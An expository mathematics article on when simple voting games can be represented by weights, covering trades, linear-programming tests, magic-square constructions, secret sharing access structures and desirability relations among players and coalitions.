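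Few graphs are threshold graphs. Chvátal and Hammer show that at most n! × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² graphs on n labelled vertices are, which is fewer than one in 18,000 when n = 10. Some of the other graphs give games that are very far from weighted, and Hof and colleagues use a ring of winning pairs as their extreme case.

### Routes through a network

In a path game, the players are the links of a network, and a coalition wins if it contains a route from a source to a target. *Path coalitional games* (2011) defines this game and a version in which the players are the nodes.

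Suppose two stations, a and b, lie between the source and the target. Link 1 runs from the source to a, and link 2 from a to the target. Link 3 runs from the source to b, and link 4 from b to the target. The minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {3,4}, as in the family's rule. If we merge a and b into one station, links 1 and 3 both lead to it, and links 2 and 4 both lead from it to the target. The winning pairs are now {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {3,4}, which form the four-cycle.

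No network with only four links gives the third game, the path. In that game, links 2 and 4 each form a route with link 1, so they would have to connect the same two points. Link 3 forms a route with link 4, so it would also form one with link 2, but {2,3} is a losing coalition. Adding a public link makes the path possible. *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (2015) defines a public link as one that belongs to no player and that any coalition can use freely. With a one-way public link from a to b in the first network, link 1 can combine with link 4, but link 3 still cannot combine with link 2.

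The game on a larger network also has no weights if two of its routes share no links and each has at least two links. We can regroup the links of these routes so that one coalition has the first link of each and the other has the rest. Both coalitions lose, because the first has no link into the target and the second has no link out of the source. Regrouping has turned two winning coalitions into two losing ones, so the game cannot be weighted.

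By Menger's theorem in graph theory, if the source and target stay connected after the loss of any single link, there are two routes between them with no link in common. So if no link runs directly from source to target, a path game can be weighted only if some link is a veto player, which engineers call a single point of failure.

A game can have a veto player and still not be weighted. If we add a link in front of the two-station network, that link is a veto player because every route must use it, but the same trade still shows that the game is not weighted. G, on the other hand, is the path game of a network in which link 1 leads to a station, and either link 2 or link 3 followed by link 4 leads from there to the target.

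### Sharing a secret

A company may want to let certain groups of employees open an encrypted file together, while other groups learn nothing about the key. In a secret sharing scheme, a dealer gives each user a piece of information, called a share, and authorised groups can combine their shares to recover the secret, here the key. A group loses no information when another user joins it, so the authorised groups are the winning coalitions of a simple game, which cryptographers call an access structure.

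Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme lets any k of n users recover the secret. For k = 2, the dealer draws a random line whose height at zero is the secret, and tells each user the line's height at a different point. Two users can reconstruct the line, but one point alone fits every possible secret. For larger k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line. The calculations use remainders after division by a prime, so that all secrets remain equally likely.

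Each share in this scheme is the same size as the secret, which is the smallest size any scheme can achieve. Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb, in *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing*, call an access structure ideal if some scheme achieves this minimum for every user. Shamir also suggested a scheme for users with different weights, in which a user of weight *w* gets a share *w* times the size of the secret. Some weighted games have a better scheme in which every share is minimal, but others do not. Beimel and colleagues prove that the constant-sum game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] has no such scheme.

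Conversely, the family's rule has an ideal scheme but no weights. The dealer gives Ann a random number and gives Bob the secret minus that number, then does the same for Cathrin and Dave with a new random number. Each pair can add its shares to get the secret. A parent and a child together hold two random numbers that reveal nothing about the secret.

Beimel and colleagues proved that a weighted access structure is ideal exactly when it has at least one of these forms:

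- **A hierarchy of at most three levels.** Each level has its own threshold, and a group is authorised if, for some level, enough of its members are at that level or above. For example, a vault might open for two directors, or for any three people who are directors or managers.
- **A tripartite structure.** The users belong to three classes, A, B and C. In one version, a group needs at least t members from C, or at least m members in total with at least m − d of them from B or C. The other version exchanges the roles of "C" and "B or C", and limits the size of B to at most d + t − m.
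- **A composition.** Take a smaller ideal weighted structure and replace one user with a group of substitutes, who have an ideal weighted structure of their own.

Two of their examples show that these forms can be hard to see from the weights. In the first, nine users have weights 16, 16, 17, 18, 19, 24, 24, 24 and 24, and a group needs a total weight of at least 92 to be authorised. A group meets this threshold if it contains all four users of weight 24, or if it has at least five members, including at least two of the five heaviest users. This is a tripartite structure in which B contains only the user of weight 19.

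In the second example, five users have weight 1, three have weight 3, and a group needs a total weight of 6. This is a composition in which any two of four members are enough. The three heavy users are three of the members, and any three light users together count as the fourth.

A composition of two ideal structures is always ideal, but a composition of two weighted ones is seldom weighted. *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (Hameed and Slinko, 2013) gives the conditions under which it is. Suppose the vault has two directors and three managers, who form the weighted game [6; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2]. If two deputies replace one manager and either can act in that manager's place, the game is still weighted, for example as [22; 11, 11, 10, 10, 2, 2], with the deputies listed last.

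If the deputies count only when both act together, the rule for opening the vault is not weighted. The two directors can open the vault, and so can two managers with both deputies. Regroup these six people into two teams, each with one director, one manager and one deputy, and neither team can open it, because one deputy without the other adds nothing.

Hameed and Slinko proved that these examples are typical. Suppose both structures are ideal and weighted, the first is not a composition, and there are no null players. Their composition is then weighted in only two cases. Either the first structure is a k-out-of-n rule, or it is of the vault's type, where k senior users or any k + 1 users are enough, and substitutes replace a junior user, any one of whom can act in that user's place. An ideal weighted structure therefore consists of nested k-out-of-n rules, with at most one game from five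 families that have two or three ranks of users. Only the vault's family can have the substitutes.

Weights are useful even when an access structure is not ideal. When Beimel and colleagues wrote, the known schemes for most access structures needed shares that grew exponentially with the number of users n, but weighted structures already had a scheme with shares of size about n^(log n).

### Sorting by several criteria

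In multi-criteria sorting, the players are the criteria for a decision. An option is acceptable if it reaches the required level on a sufficient set of criteria, and these sets are the winning coalitions. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) compares this general model with a simpler one, MR-Sort, in which each criterion has a weight and the total weight of the criteria an option meets must reach a threshold.

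One of Ersek Uyanık's examples is an exam in French, English, mathematics and physics. To pass, a student needs at least 12 out of 20 in one of the two languages and in one of the two sciences. This is the four-cycle again, so MR-Sort cannot express it. A rule that requires at least 12 in any three of the four subjects would be weighted.

A points system can still work for the exam if pairs of criteria also earn points. Suppose each subject in which a student reaches 12 is worth 2 points, each combination of a language and a science earns 1 extra point, and the pass mark is 5. A student who reaches 12 in French and physics gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points and passes, while one who reaches 12 only in the two languages gets 4 and fails.

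This extension makes a large difference when there are more criteria. With six, there are 16,353 possible rules, counting rules that differ only in the names of the criteria as one and including the two trivial rules that accept or reject everything. Ersek Uyanık found that ordinary weights can express only 1,113 of them, about 7%. Adding points for pairs makes it possible to express another 14,902, and the last 338 need points for groups of three.

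In practice, the person making the decision may not have a rule in mind, let alone a set of weights. An analyst can find the rule by asking about particular cases, such as a student who reaches 12 only in French and mathematics. If that student should pass, so should anyone who also succeeds in other subjects, and if not, a student who succeeds in French alone or mathematics alone should fail too. Because each answer can settle several cases, the analyst does not have to ask about all sixteen sets of subjects. Ersek Uyanık calculated the order of questioning that needs the fewest questions on average. With four criteria, it takes six to ten questions, and about 7.7 on average, to identify any of the 168 possible rules. Here, rules that differ only in which subject plays which role are counted separately.

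## Is there an exact test for whether weights exist?

A set of weights proves that a game is weighted, and a trade proves that it is not. Both are easy to check once found. It is less obvious why every game must have one or the other.

A simple game is weighted exactly when it is trade robust, meaning it has no trade of any length. Calvin Elgot proved this in 1960 in the language of threshold logic, and Freixas, Freixas and Kurz also credit Chow. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) gives the definitions used in threshold logic. A function is k-summable if, for some r from 2 to k, r true points and r false points have the same sum, with repeats allowed, and it is asummable if it is not k-summable for any k. A point is a coalition written as a row of zeros and ones, so the sum of r points counts how often each player appears. If r true points and r false points have the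 same sum, they form a trade of length r.

Taylor and Zwicker found the theorem independently in 1992 and stated it in terms of voters who change coalitions. *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* (2026) still cites it in that form. Tatyana Gvozdeva writes in the thesis *Simple Games: Weightedness and Generalizations* (2012) that it is hard to settle who proved the theorem first, because Saburo Muroga regarded some of the early versions as restatements of classical theorems on linear inequalities. Gvozdeva also notes that Taylor and Zwicker's proof does not use monotonicity.

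### Why every game has weights or a trade

We already have half of the proof, because the addition that ruled out weights for the family's rule also rules them out for any game with a trade.

The other half uses geometry. Each coalition is a point with one coordinate per player, equal to 1 if the player belongs to the coalition and 0 if not. With three players, the coalitions are the eight corners of a cube. Given weights w1, ..., wn, a point x has weight w1x1 + ... + wnxn, and the points of weight q form a flat surface. The weights represent the game if every winning corner lies on or above this surface and every losing corner lies below it.

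All the averages of winning corners, including those that count some corners more heavily than others, fill a region called the convex hull of the winning corners. The losing corners also have a convex hull, and the two hulls may or may not share a point.

Suppose the winning and losing hulls share no point. Let a in the winning hull and b in the losing hull be the closest pair of points, and use the differences a1 − b1, ..., an − bn as weights. No winning corner weighs less than a. If one did, a short step from a towards that corner would stay inside the winning hull and come closer to b. For the same reason, no losing corner weighs more than b. The point a outweighs b by the square of the distance between them, so any quota between their weights separates the winning coalitions from the losing ones. If a weight is negative, it belongs to a null player and we can replace it with zero.

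In simple majority among three players, for example, the closest points are (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), the centre of the triangle formed by the three pairs, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the centre of the triangle formed by the three single players. Each player's weight is therefore 1/3. A pair weighs 2/3 and a single player 1/3, so a quota of 1/2 works.

Now suppose the hulls have a point in common. In the family's rule, both contain (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is halfway between {Ann, Bob} and {Cathrin, Dave} and also halfway between {Ann, Cathrin} and {Bob, Dave}. In general, the common point is an average of winning corners and also an average of losing corners. In each average, the corners have shares that add up to 1.

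These shares satisfy linear equations with whole-number coefficients, so if any shares work, some set of fractions works too. Multiplying the fractions by a common denominator D turns them into whole numbers, and listing each coalition that many times gives a list of D winning coalitions and a list of D losing ones. Each player appears equally often in both lists because the two averages agree in every coordinate, so the lists form a trade of length D.

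### A calculation that finds one or the other

Freixas, Freixas and Kurz call the geometric approach elegant but not very efficient in practice. The usual tool is a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and minimize or maximize a linear expression.

Consider a firm with two partners and four associates, in which a proposal needs three votes, including at least one from a partner. The game has 16 minimal winning coalitions and 10 maximal losing ones, but they come in only five kinds. Since interchangeable players can have equal weights, we need only a weight a for each partner, a weight b for each associate and a quota q. We also add an unknown s for the amount by which winning coalitions may fall short of the quota. The program is to make s as small as possible, with a, b and s non-negative, subject to these inequalities:

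| Coalition | Result | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| one partner, two associates | wins | a + 2b + s ≥ q |
| two partners, one associate | wins | 2a + b + s ≥ q |
| one partner, one associate | loses | a + b + 1 ≤ q |
| two partners | loses | 2a + 1 ≤ q |
| four associates | loses | 4b + 1 ≤ q |

The 1 in the last three rows keeps the losing coalitions clearly below the quota. If a game has weights, we can multiply them until the gap is at least 1, so the smallest s is 0.

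If a game has no weights, the smallest s is 1. It is never more than 1, because we can set all the weights to 0 and both q and s to 1. If s were below 1, every winning coalition would weigh more than q − 1 and every losing coalition at most q − 1, so the weights would represent the game.

For the firm, the smallest s is 1. To see this, take the first inequality twice and the last two once each:

2a + 4b + 2s ≥ 2q and 2a + 4b + 2 ≤ 2q.

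Together, the inequalities give s ≥ 1, whatever the weights. The multipliers 2, 0, 0, 1 and 1 that we used for the five inequalities also correspond to a trade. Two coalitions, each with one partner and two associates, regroup into one coalition of two partners and one of four associates.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose unknowns are multipliers of this kind. Solving the dual gives the combination of inequalities that proves the strongest bound. By the duality theorem, if the original program has an optimum, the strongest bound equals it. For the firm, the dual solution is 1, 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, and doubling it gives whole numbers.

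In other games, a player may appear more often in the losing list than in the winning one. We can then delete the player from some of the losing coalitions, and those coalitions will still lose. So solving the program and its dual always gives either weights or a trade, and this proves the theorem a second way.

The multipliers for the firm refer to kinds of coalition, not to named people. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz prove that this makes no difference, since actual players can always carry out a trade that balances the numbers of each kind of player. For instance, one partner and two associates can join the first coalition, and the other three people can join the second.

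A small change to the rule can change the answer. If proposals at the firm needed four votes, still including at least one from a partner, the smallest s would be 0, and one solution would be [9; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2].

Treating the quota as an unknown reduces the number of inequalities in the program. Otherwise, we would need one for every pair of a winning and a losing coalition, which for the firm's full lists means 160 inequalities instead of 26. Kurz (2011), in *On Minimum Sum Representations for Weighted Voting Games*, combined this technique with others, such as starting each program from the solution of a similar one, and listed all the weighted games with nine players in eight days, compared with about four months for an earlier listing.

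### Magic squares

The family's rule, the US legislature, the Canadian formula and the Fano plane game all have trades of length two. Gvozdeva and Slinko report that Taylor and Zwicker observed the same of most games without weights. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses one such trade pattern, with two true and two false points, to show that no function in an infinite family of Boolean functions has weights.

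But Winder showed in 1962 that no fixed length is enough for all games. According to *A complete classification of equational classes of threshold functions included in clones* (2013), Taylor and Zwicker proved that, for every k ≥ 2, some functions are k-asummable but not (k+1)-asummable. The shortest trade for these functions has length k + 1.

The best-known examples come from magic squares. Gvozdeva's thesis uses this one, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

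| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

The players are the numbers from 1 to 9. Any coalition of four or more wins, and any coalition of one or two loses. A coalition of three wins if its numbers add up to more than 15 and loses if they add up to less. Exactly eight coalitions of three add up to 15, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of the 3×3 magic square. The rows win, and the columns and diagonals lose.

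No weights can represent this game, because the three rows contain the same nine players as the three columns and so form a trade of length three with them. The game is still close to being weighted. If we give each player a weight of 100 plus their number, every row, column and diagonal weighs 315, any two players weigh at most 217, and any four weigh at least 410. A quota of 315 therefore leaves only eight of the 512 coalitions in doubt, the ones that weigh exactly 315.

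No shorter trade exists. In any trade, each winning coalition weighs at least 315 and each losing coalition weighs at most 315. The two lists have the same total weight, so every coalition must weigh exactly 315. The winning coalitions are therefore rows, and the losing ones are columns or diagonals. Every column and diagonal contains one player from each row, so all three rows must appear in the winning list.

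Larger squares work the same way. Taylor and Zwicker call a k by k square rigid if every row and column has the same total and no other set of entries has that total. They proved that a rigid square exists for every k from 3 upwards. If we use the entries as weights and the common total as the quota, but let the rows win and the columns lose, the rows and columns form a trade of length k. Again, no trade is shorter, because each column needs a player from every row.

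Gabelman built games of this type for small numbers of players in 1961. Freixas and Molinero (2009) note in *Weightedness for Simple Games with Less than 9 Voters* that the game from a k by k square has k² players, so this construction needs a hundred players to produce a shortest trade of length ten.

### Longer trades with fewer players

Gvozdeva and Slinko found a more compact construction. In their nine-player example, players 1 to 9 have weights 1, 2, 5, 6, 10, 106, 105, 100 and 101 respectively. Coalitions weighing more than 112 win, and those weighing less lose. Eight coalitions weigh exactly 112, and each of players 6 to 9 belongs to two of them, one winning and one losing.

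| Heavy player | Winning coalition | Losing coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | {4,6} | {1,3,6} |
| 7 | {2,3,7} | {1,4,7} |
| 8 | {1,3,4,8} | {2,5,8} |
| 9 | {1,5,9} | {3,4,9} |

The four winning coalitions together contain players 1, 3 and 4 twice each and every other player once. The four losing coalitions do too, so the eight form a trade of length four. As with the magic square, every coalition in any trade must have a total weight exactly equal to the quota.

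A trade that uses the winning coalition in one row must use the losing coalition in that row equally often, because no other coalition whose weight equals the quota contains the same heavy player. Among these coalitions, player 5 is in a winning one only with player 9 and in a losing one only with player 8, so a trade must use the rows for players 8 and 9 equally often. For the same reason, player 2 forces a trade to use the rows for players 7 and 8 equally often. Player 1 then appears equally often in winning and losing coalitions only if the trade uses the first row as often as the other three. A trade must therefore include all four rows.

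The general construction starts from m light players whose weights satisfy several equalities between sets, such as 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 + 6 = 2 + 5 in this example. For each equality, it adds a heavy player who brings both sides up to the quota. Peter Fishburn had proved that for every m ≥ 5, some weights satisfy m − 1 equalities that cancel out only when we use all of them. The resulting game has 2m − 1 players and a shortest trade of length m − 1. So for every n ≥ 9, some n-player game has no trade shorter than (n − 1)/2, rounded down.

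Fishburn conjectured that m weights could never satisfy m equalities of this kind. Marston Conder and Slinko found a counterexample with seven weights, which gives a game with 14 players and a shortest trade of length seven. Conder then checked that examples exist for every m from 7 to 13.

### An upper limit on the length

Taylor and Zwicker proved that a game with n players is weighted if it has no trade of length up to 2^(2^n). This bound made the test finite, although nobody could carry it out by trying every list of coalitions.

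Gvozdeva and Slinko reduced the limit to (n + 1)n^(n/2). They pair each winning coalition in a trade with a losing one and subtract the losing coalition's point from the winning coalition's, which gives a row of numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. In a trade, these rows add up to zero. If the rows of a game can add up to zero, then n + 1 or fewer different rows can do so, with suitable repetitions. The repetition counts solve a system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule expresses them in terms of determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables of coefficients. By Hadamard's inequality, none of these determinants exceeds n^(n/2).

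In *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights*, Kawana and Matsui (2021) improved the limit again with a proof based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities closely related to duality. They showed that if a game with n players has no weights, it has a trade no longer than the largest determinant of any (n + 1) × (n + 1) table of zeros and ones. The proof treats coalitions separately instead of in pairs, which keeps the coefficients to zeros and ones. The total length of the trade is then a single determinant instead of a sum of n + 1 large terms.

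| Players | Length that some game needs | Kawana and Matsui's limit | Gvozdeva and Slinko's limit | Taylor and Zwicker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 1,512 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 9 | 4 | 320 | 196,830 | about 10¹⁵⁴ |
| 14 | 7 | 131,072 | about 1.6 billion | about 10⁴⁹³² |

Even the best limit on trade length is far above the longest trades that the known constructions require. A linear program finds a trade without searching through all the shorter lists.

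### How the description of the game affects the test

Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. The test is therefore fast if we already have the lists of minimal winning and maximal losing coalitions. Freixas, Molinero and colleagues show that a list of all the winning coalitions is also enough. If we remove a single player from each winning coalition in every possible way, the results that lose include all the maximal losing coalitions.

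Peled and Simeone (1985) and Hegedüs and Megiddo (1996) proved that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether weights exist, given only a list of the minimal winning coalitions. This holds even though there may be exponentially more maximal losing coalitions, as in the game with twenty players in ten pairs.

One test for weights first looks for two minimal winning coalitions that both lose after exchanging one player each. If they exist, the game has no weights and we can stop, as happens with the game with ten pairs. Otherwise, we can rank the players by influence, and the list of maximal losing coalitions cannot be much longer than the list of minimal winning ones.

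To see why, let L be a maximal losing coalition and i the lowest-ranked player outside it. If i joins, L wins, so L and i together contain a minimal winning coalition S, and S includes i. S must also include every member of L who ranks above i, because L would still lose if i replaced any one of them. Everyone who ranks below i already belongs to L. So L consists of the members of S above i and all the players below i.

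We can therefore find every maximal losing coalition by trying each member i of each minimal winning coalition S. For example, in the game G, trying player 3 in {1,3,4} gives {1,4}. With n players, each minimal winning coalition gives at most n candidates. After discarding those that are not maximal losing coalitions, we can write down the linear program. We can also start from a list of maximal losing coalitions, since it gives the minimal winning coalitions of the dual game, which is weighted exactly when the original is.

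These results concern the time relative to the length of the list, which may itself be far too long to write down. In the US House of Representatives alone, there are more than 10¹²⁹ ways to choose 218 of the 435 members. For such a rule, it is better to count players by kind. A coalition in the federal legislature is then described by its number of representatives, its number of senators, and whether it includes the president and the vice president. This gives only 176,144 kinds of coalition.

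A rule without this much symmetry may still have a short description, such as a logical formula. Freixas, Molinero and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given formula describes a simple game is co-NP-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can never be true, and no polynomial-time method is known for that.

Weights are a short description too, and they can make other questions harder. From a full list of winning coalitions, a computer can quickly decide whether a game is strong. Freixas, Molinero and colleagues show that the same question is co-NP-complete given only the weights and the quota. Suppose the weights are whole numbers that add up to 2s, and the quota is s + 1. The game fails to be strong exactly when some coalition weighs s, because then neither it nor its complement reaches the quota. Finding out whether such a coalition exists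 means deciding whether the weights can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is an NP-complete problem.

### How large the weights must be

Determinants also limit how large whole-number weights need to be. The inequalities of the linear program define a region with flat sides, and at each corner n + 1 of them hold as equations. By Cramer's rule, the weights and the quota there are fractions with the same denominator, so their numerators can serve as whole-number weights and a quota.

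Muroga gave bounds of this kind in 1971, and Kawana and Matsui sharpened them. No game with n players needs a weight larger than the largest determinant of an n by n matrix of zeros and ones. The quota need not exceed the largest determinant of such a matrix with n + 1 rows and columns. Kurz calculated the largest values that games with up to nine players require, so the bounds can be compared with these values.

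| Players | Largest weight needed | Limit on weights | Largest quota needed | Limit on quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 32 |
| 7 | 18 | 32 | 40 | 56 |
| 8 | 42 | 56 | 105 | 144 |
| 9 | 110 | 144 | 295 | 320 |

For larger games, Hadamard's inequality limits the weights to at most (n + 1)^((n+1)/2)/2ⁿ. Johan Håstad proved in 1994 that some threshold functions need weights that grow at about this rate.

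A linear program can also compute the weights with the smallest total. Kurz found that for games with up to seven players, these weights are always whole numbers. With eight players, there are 280 exceptions, all of which involve halves.

The smallest whole-number weights are unique for up to seven players, but 154 games with eight players have two sets of weights with the same smallest total. With nine players, 76,586 games have more than one such set, and some have three. Many of these cases arise because interchangeable players have slightly different weights. In the game [49; 24, 19, 15, 8, 7, 7, 6, 2, 2], the fifth, sixth and seventh players are interchangeable, so any of them can have the weight 6.

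If we insist on equal weights for interchangeable players, the smallest set is unique for up to eight players, and 13,250 games with nine players have two. One of them has a quota of 46 and these two sets of weights, which both add up to 94:

- 33, 13, 12, 9, 8, 8, 7, 2, 2
- 33, 13, 12, 10, 8, 8, 6, 2, 2

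## Is it enough that the players can be ranked by influence?

Weights rank the players. If player i weighs at least as much as player j, then i can replace j in any winning coalition and the coalition will still win. The players under the family's rule cannot all be ranked this way, which is one way to show that the rule has no weights. Canada's amending formula has no weights either, even though its players can be ranked this way.

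### Comparing two players

Isbell's desirability relation compares players' influence without using weights. Player i is at least as desirable as player j if every coalition that contains neither of them and wins when j joins also wins when i joins. If each is at least as desirable as the other, the two are interchangeable. A game is complete if the relation compares every pair of players. Because the relation is transitive, the players in a complete game have a single ranking, possibly with ties.

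Every weighted game is complete, because a heavier player is at least as desirable as a lighter one. In the family's rule, Ann and Bob are interchangeable, and so are Cathrin and Dave, but we cannot compare a parent with a child. Bob wins with Ann but loses with Cathrin, while Dave wins with Cathrin but loses with Ann.

Taylor and Zwicker proved that a game is complete exactly when it is swap robust, meaning that two winning coalitions can never both become losing by exchanging one player each. If players i and j are not comparable, some coalition S wins with i but not with j, and some coalition T wins with j but not with i. When S with i and T with j exchange these two players, both lose. Conversely, if an exchange of one player each makes two winning coalitions lose, the two players exchanged are not comparable. The US legislature is not swap robust, so it is not complete. In graph games,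 where every minimal winning coalition is a pair, a ranking of the players is enough to guarantee weights.

### Classes and profiles

In a complete game, interchangeable players form classes, and the ranking puts the classes in order. With the 2021 census figures, the Canadian formula requires seven provinces, including either Ontario or all three of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Ontario alone forms the highest class, those three provinces form the next, and the six smaller provinces form the lowest.

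The profile of a coalition is the number of members it has from each class, starting with the most influential class. A coalition of Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and any four of the smaller provinces has the profile (0, 3, 4). Coalitions with the same profile either all win or all lose, so we need to consider only 56 profiles instead of 1,024 coalitions.

The ranking shortens the description further. A winning profile is shift-minimal if a coalition with that profile loses whenever one member leaves or a player from a lower class replaces a member. Ontario, Quebec and five of the six small provinces form a minimal winning coalition, since six provinces are never enough. But their profile, (1, 1, 5), is not shift-minimal, because the coalition would still win if the sixth small province replaced Quebec. The only shift-minimal winning profiles are (1, 0, 6) and (0, 3, 4), which replace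 a list of 99 minimal winning coalitions.

We get the other winning profiles from the shift-minimal ones by adding members or replacing members with players from higher classes. So a profile wins if it matches or exceeds some shift-minimal winning profile in the number of members from the top class, from the top two classes together, and so on until all classes are counted.

Carreras and Freixas proved in 1996 that the class sizes and the list of shift-minimal winning profiles determine a complete game, apart from the players' names. Kurz and Tautenhahn (2014), in *Classes of complete simple games that are all weighted*, explain which lists are possible. No profile may be obtainable from another by adding members or replacing existing ones with members of higher classes. For any two neighbouring classes, some profile must also include a member of the higher class and leave out a member of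 the lower one. Replacing that higher member with the lower one makes a winning coalition lose, so the two classes differ in influence.

### Six players are enough for an exception

Every complete game with up to five players is weighted. Kurz counts 60 complete six-player games that are not weighted. One of them is the firm of two partners and four associates in which a proposal needs three votes, including at least one from a partner. Partners rank above associates, and the only shift-minimal winning profile is (1, 2). *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014) uses the same rule as its introductory example.

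The partners are P and Q, and the associates are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the trade that rules out weights, the winning coalitions {P,1,2} and {Q,3,4} exchange associates 1 and 2 for partner Q and become the losing coalitions {P,Q} and {1,2,3,4}. From the ranking we know that a partner is worth at least as much as one associate, but not how a partner compares with two associates. In this game, that depends on who else is in the coalition. P needs two more votes, so adding two associates helps more than adding Q, while associates 3 and 4 need a partner, so adding Q helps more than adding two associates.

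The Canadian formula once had this form. With the older population shares that Freixas and colleagues use, Ontario and Quebec were interchangeable, and an amendment needed seven provinces, including at least one of these two.

Changing the number of votes that the firm requires shows how narrowly a ranked rule can miss having weights.

| Votes needed, including a partner's | Representation |
|---|---|
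| 1 | [1; 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| 2 | [5; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | [9; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2] |
| 5 | [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| 6 | [6; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] |

The trade in the third row depends on a winning coalition of one partner and two associates, with two more associates outside it. If two votes are enough to win, the coalition has only one associate to give away, and if it needs four votes, only one associate is left outside.

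Freixas and colleagues prove the general result for complete games with a single shift-minimal winning profile and no veto or null players. If such a game has two classes, it is weighted exactly when the profile includes either one member of the lower class or all but one. If it has three or more classes, it is never weighted. The UN Security Council also has two classes and a single shift-minimal winning profile, (5, 4), but its permanent members have vetoes. With the permanent members set aside, the rule simply counts the other members' votes, so the Council's rule has weights.

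The class sizes alone sometimes guarantee that a complete game has weights. If all the players are interchangeable, a coalition wins when it has enough members, so the game has weights. For two classes, Kurz and Tautenhahn show that some complete game lacks weights whenever the upper class has at least two players and the lower class at least four. They conjecture that all other sizes of two classes guarantee weights. With six or more classes, there is a complete game without weights for every choice of sizes.

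### Comparing whole coalitions

The firm's rule fails when we compare a partner with two associates, so a natural remedy is to require that coalitions, as well as players, be comparable. A coalition A is at least as desirable as a coalition B if, for every group R of players outside both, A and R together win whenever B and R together do. Lapidot introduced this relation in 1968, the same year as the master's thesis from which *The counting vector of a simple game* (1972) comes. In a weighted game, the heavier of two coalitions is always at least as desirable as the other.

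Requiring this relation to compare every pair of coalitions is equivalent to ruling out trades of length two. *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* gives a short proof. If coalitions A and B are not comparable, some group R wins with A but not with B, and another group R′ wins with B but not with A. Swapping A and B between the winning coalitions A ∪ R and B ∪ R′ then makes both lose.

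Conversely, take any trade of length two. Let A be the players who leave one of the winning coalitions, B the players who replace them, and R the players who stay. Let R′ be the players who stay in the other winning coalition. Each player must appear equally often before and after the trade, so the other coalition gives up exactly B and receives exactly A. Therefore R wins with A but not with B, and R′ wins with B but not with A. In the firm's trade, A is {1,2}, B is {Q}, R is {P} and R′ is {3,4}.

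Requiring every two coalitions to be comparable is much stronger than requiring a ranking of single players. Freixas and colleagues enumerated the complete games with eight players and found that all 13,445,024 that are not weighted have a trade of length two. The same holds for fewer players, so a game with up to eight players is always weighted if every two coalitions are comparable. Herranz proved in 2011 that such a game is also weighted if it has only two classes, for any number of players. With three classes, the condition is enough for up to ten players, but four games with eleven players are exceptions.

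### Nine players

Freixas and colleagues also give an exception with nine players, the smallest number possible. They describe it by profiles, but weights make it easier to follow. The top player has weight 7, two players have weight 5, three have weight 3 and three have weight 1. Coalitions heavier than 10 win and lighter ones lose. Those that weigh exactly 10 are of five kinds:

| Members' weights | Result |
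|---|---|
| 7, 3 | wins |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | wins |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | loses |
| 5, 5 | loses |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | loses |

As in the magic-square games, every coalition in a trade must weigh exactly 10. We can therefore check all the possible trades of length two:

- Two coalitions of the kind 7, 3 contain the top player twice, so both losing coalitions would have to be 7, 1, 1, 1. But the winning ones contain no players of weight 1.
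- One coalition of each winning kind gives a single player of weight 5, while losing coalitions contain such players only in pairs.
- Two coalitions of the kind 5, 3, 1, 1 could give 5, 5, but the remaining members would be 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1. That is not one of the losing kinds, and the game has only three players of weight 1.

Any two coalitions are comparable, but the game still has a trade of length three. The players in three winning coalitions, one of the kind 7, 3 and two of the kind 5, 3, 1, 1, can regroup into three losing coalitions, one of each losing kind. Therefore no weights can represent the game.

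### Comparisons that go in a circle

Unlike comparisons between players, comparisons between coalitions can form a cycle. *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* gives an example with fifteen players, five each of weights 20, 15 and 12. A coalition wins if it weighs at least 177 or exactly 175, so a coalition of weight 176 loses. Let a1 and a2 be players of weight 20, b1 and b2 players of weight 15, and c1, c2 and c3 players of weight 12. The coalitions X = {a1, a2, b1}, Y = {a1, c1, c2, c3} and Z = {b1, b2, c1, c2} weigh 55, 56 and 54.

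| Weights of the players who join | Wins | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| three 20s, four 15s | X, total 175 | Y, total 176 |
| four 20s, two 15s, one 12 | Y, total 178 | Z, total 176 |
| two 20s, three 15s, three 12s | Z, total 175 | X, total 176 |

The game has no trade of length two, so using other helpers never reverses any of these comparisons. X is therefore strictly more desirable than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. No weights can produce this cycle, because X would have to be heavier than Y, Y heavier than Z, and Z heavier than X.

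Bezalel Peleg conjectured that a game has weights if all its coalitions are comparable and it has none of these circles. Ezra Einy refuted the conjecture in *The desirability relation of simple games* (1985) with a proper game of nine players in five classes of sizes 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The nine-player game with weights 7, 5, 3 and 1 has no circles either, although it is not proper.

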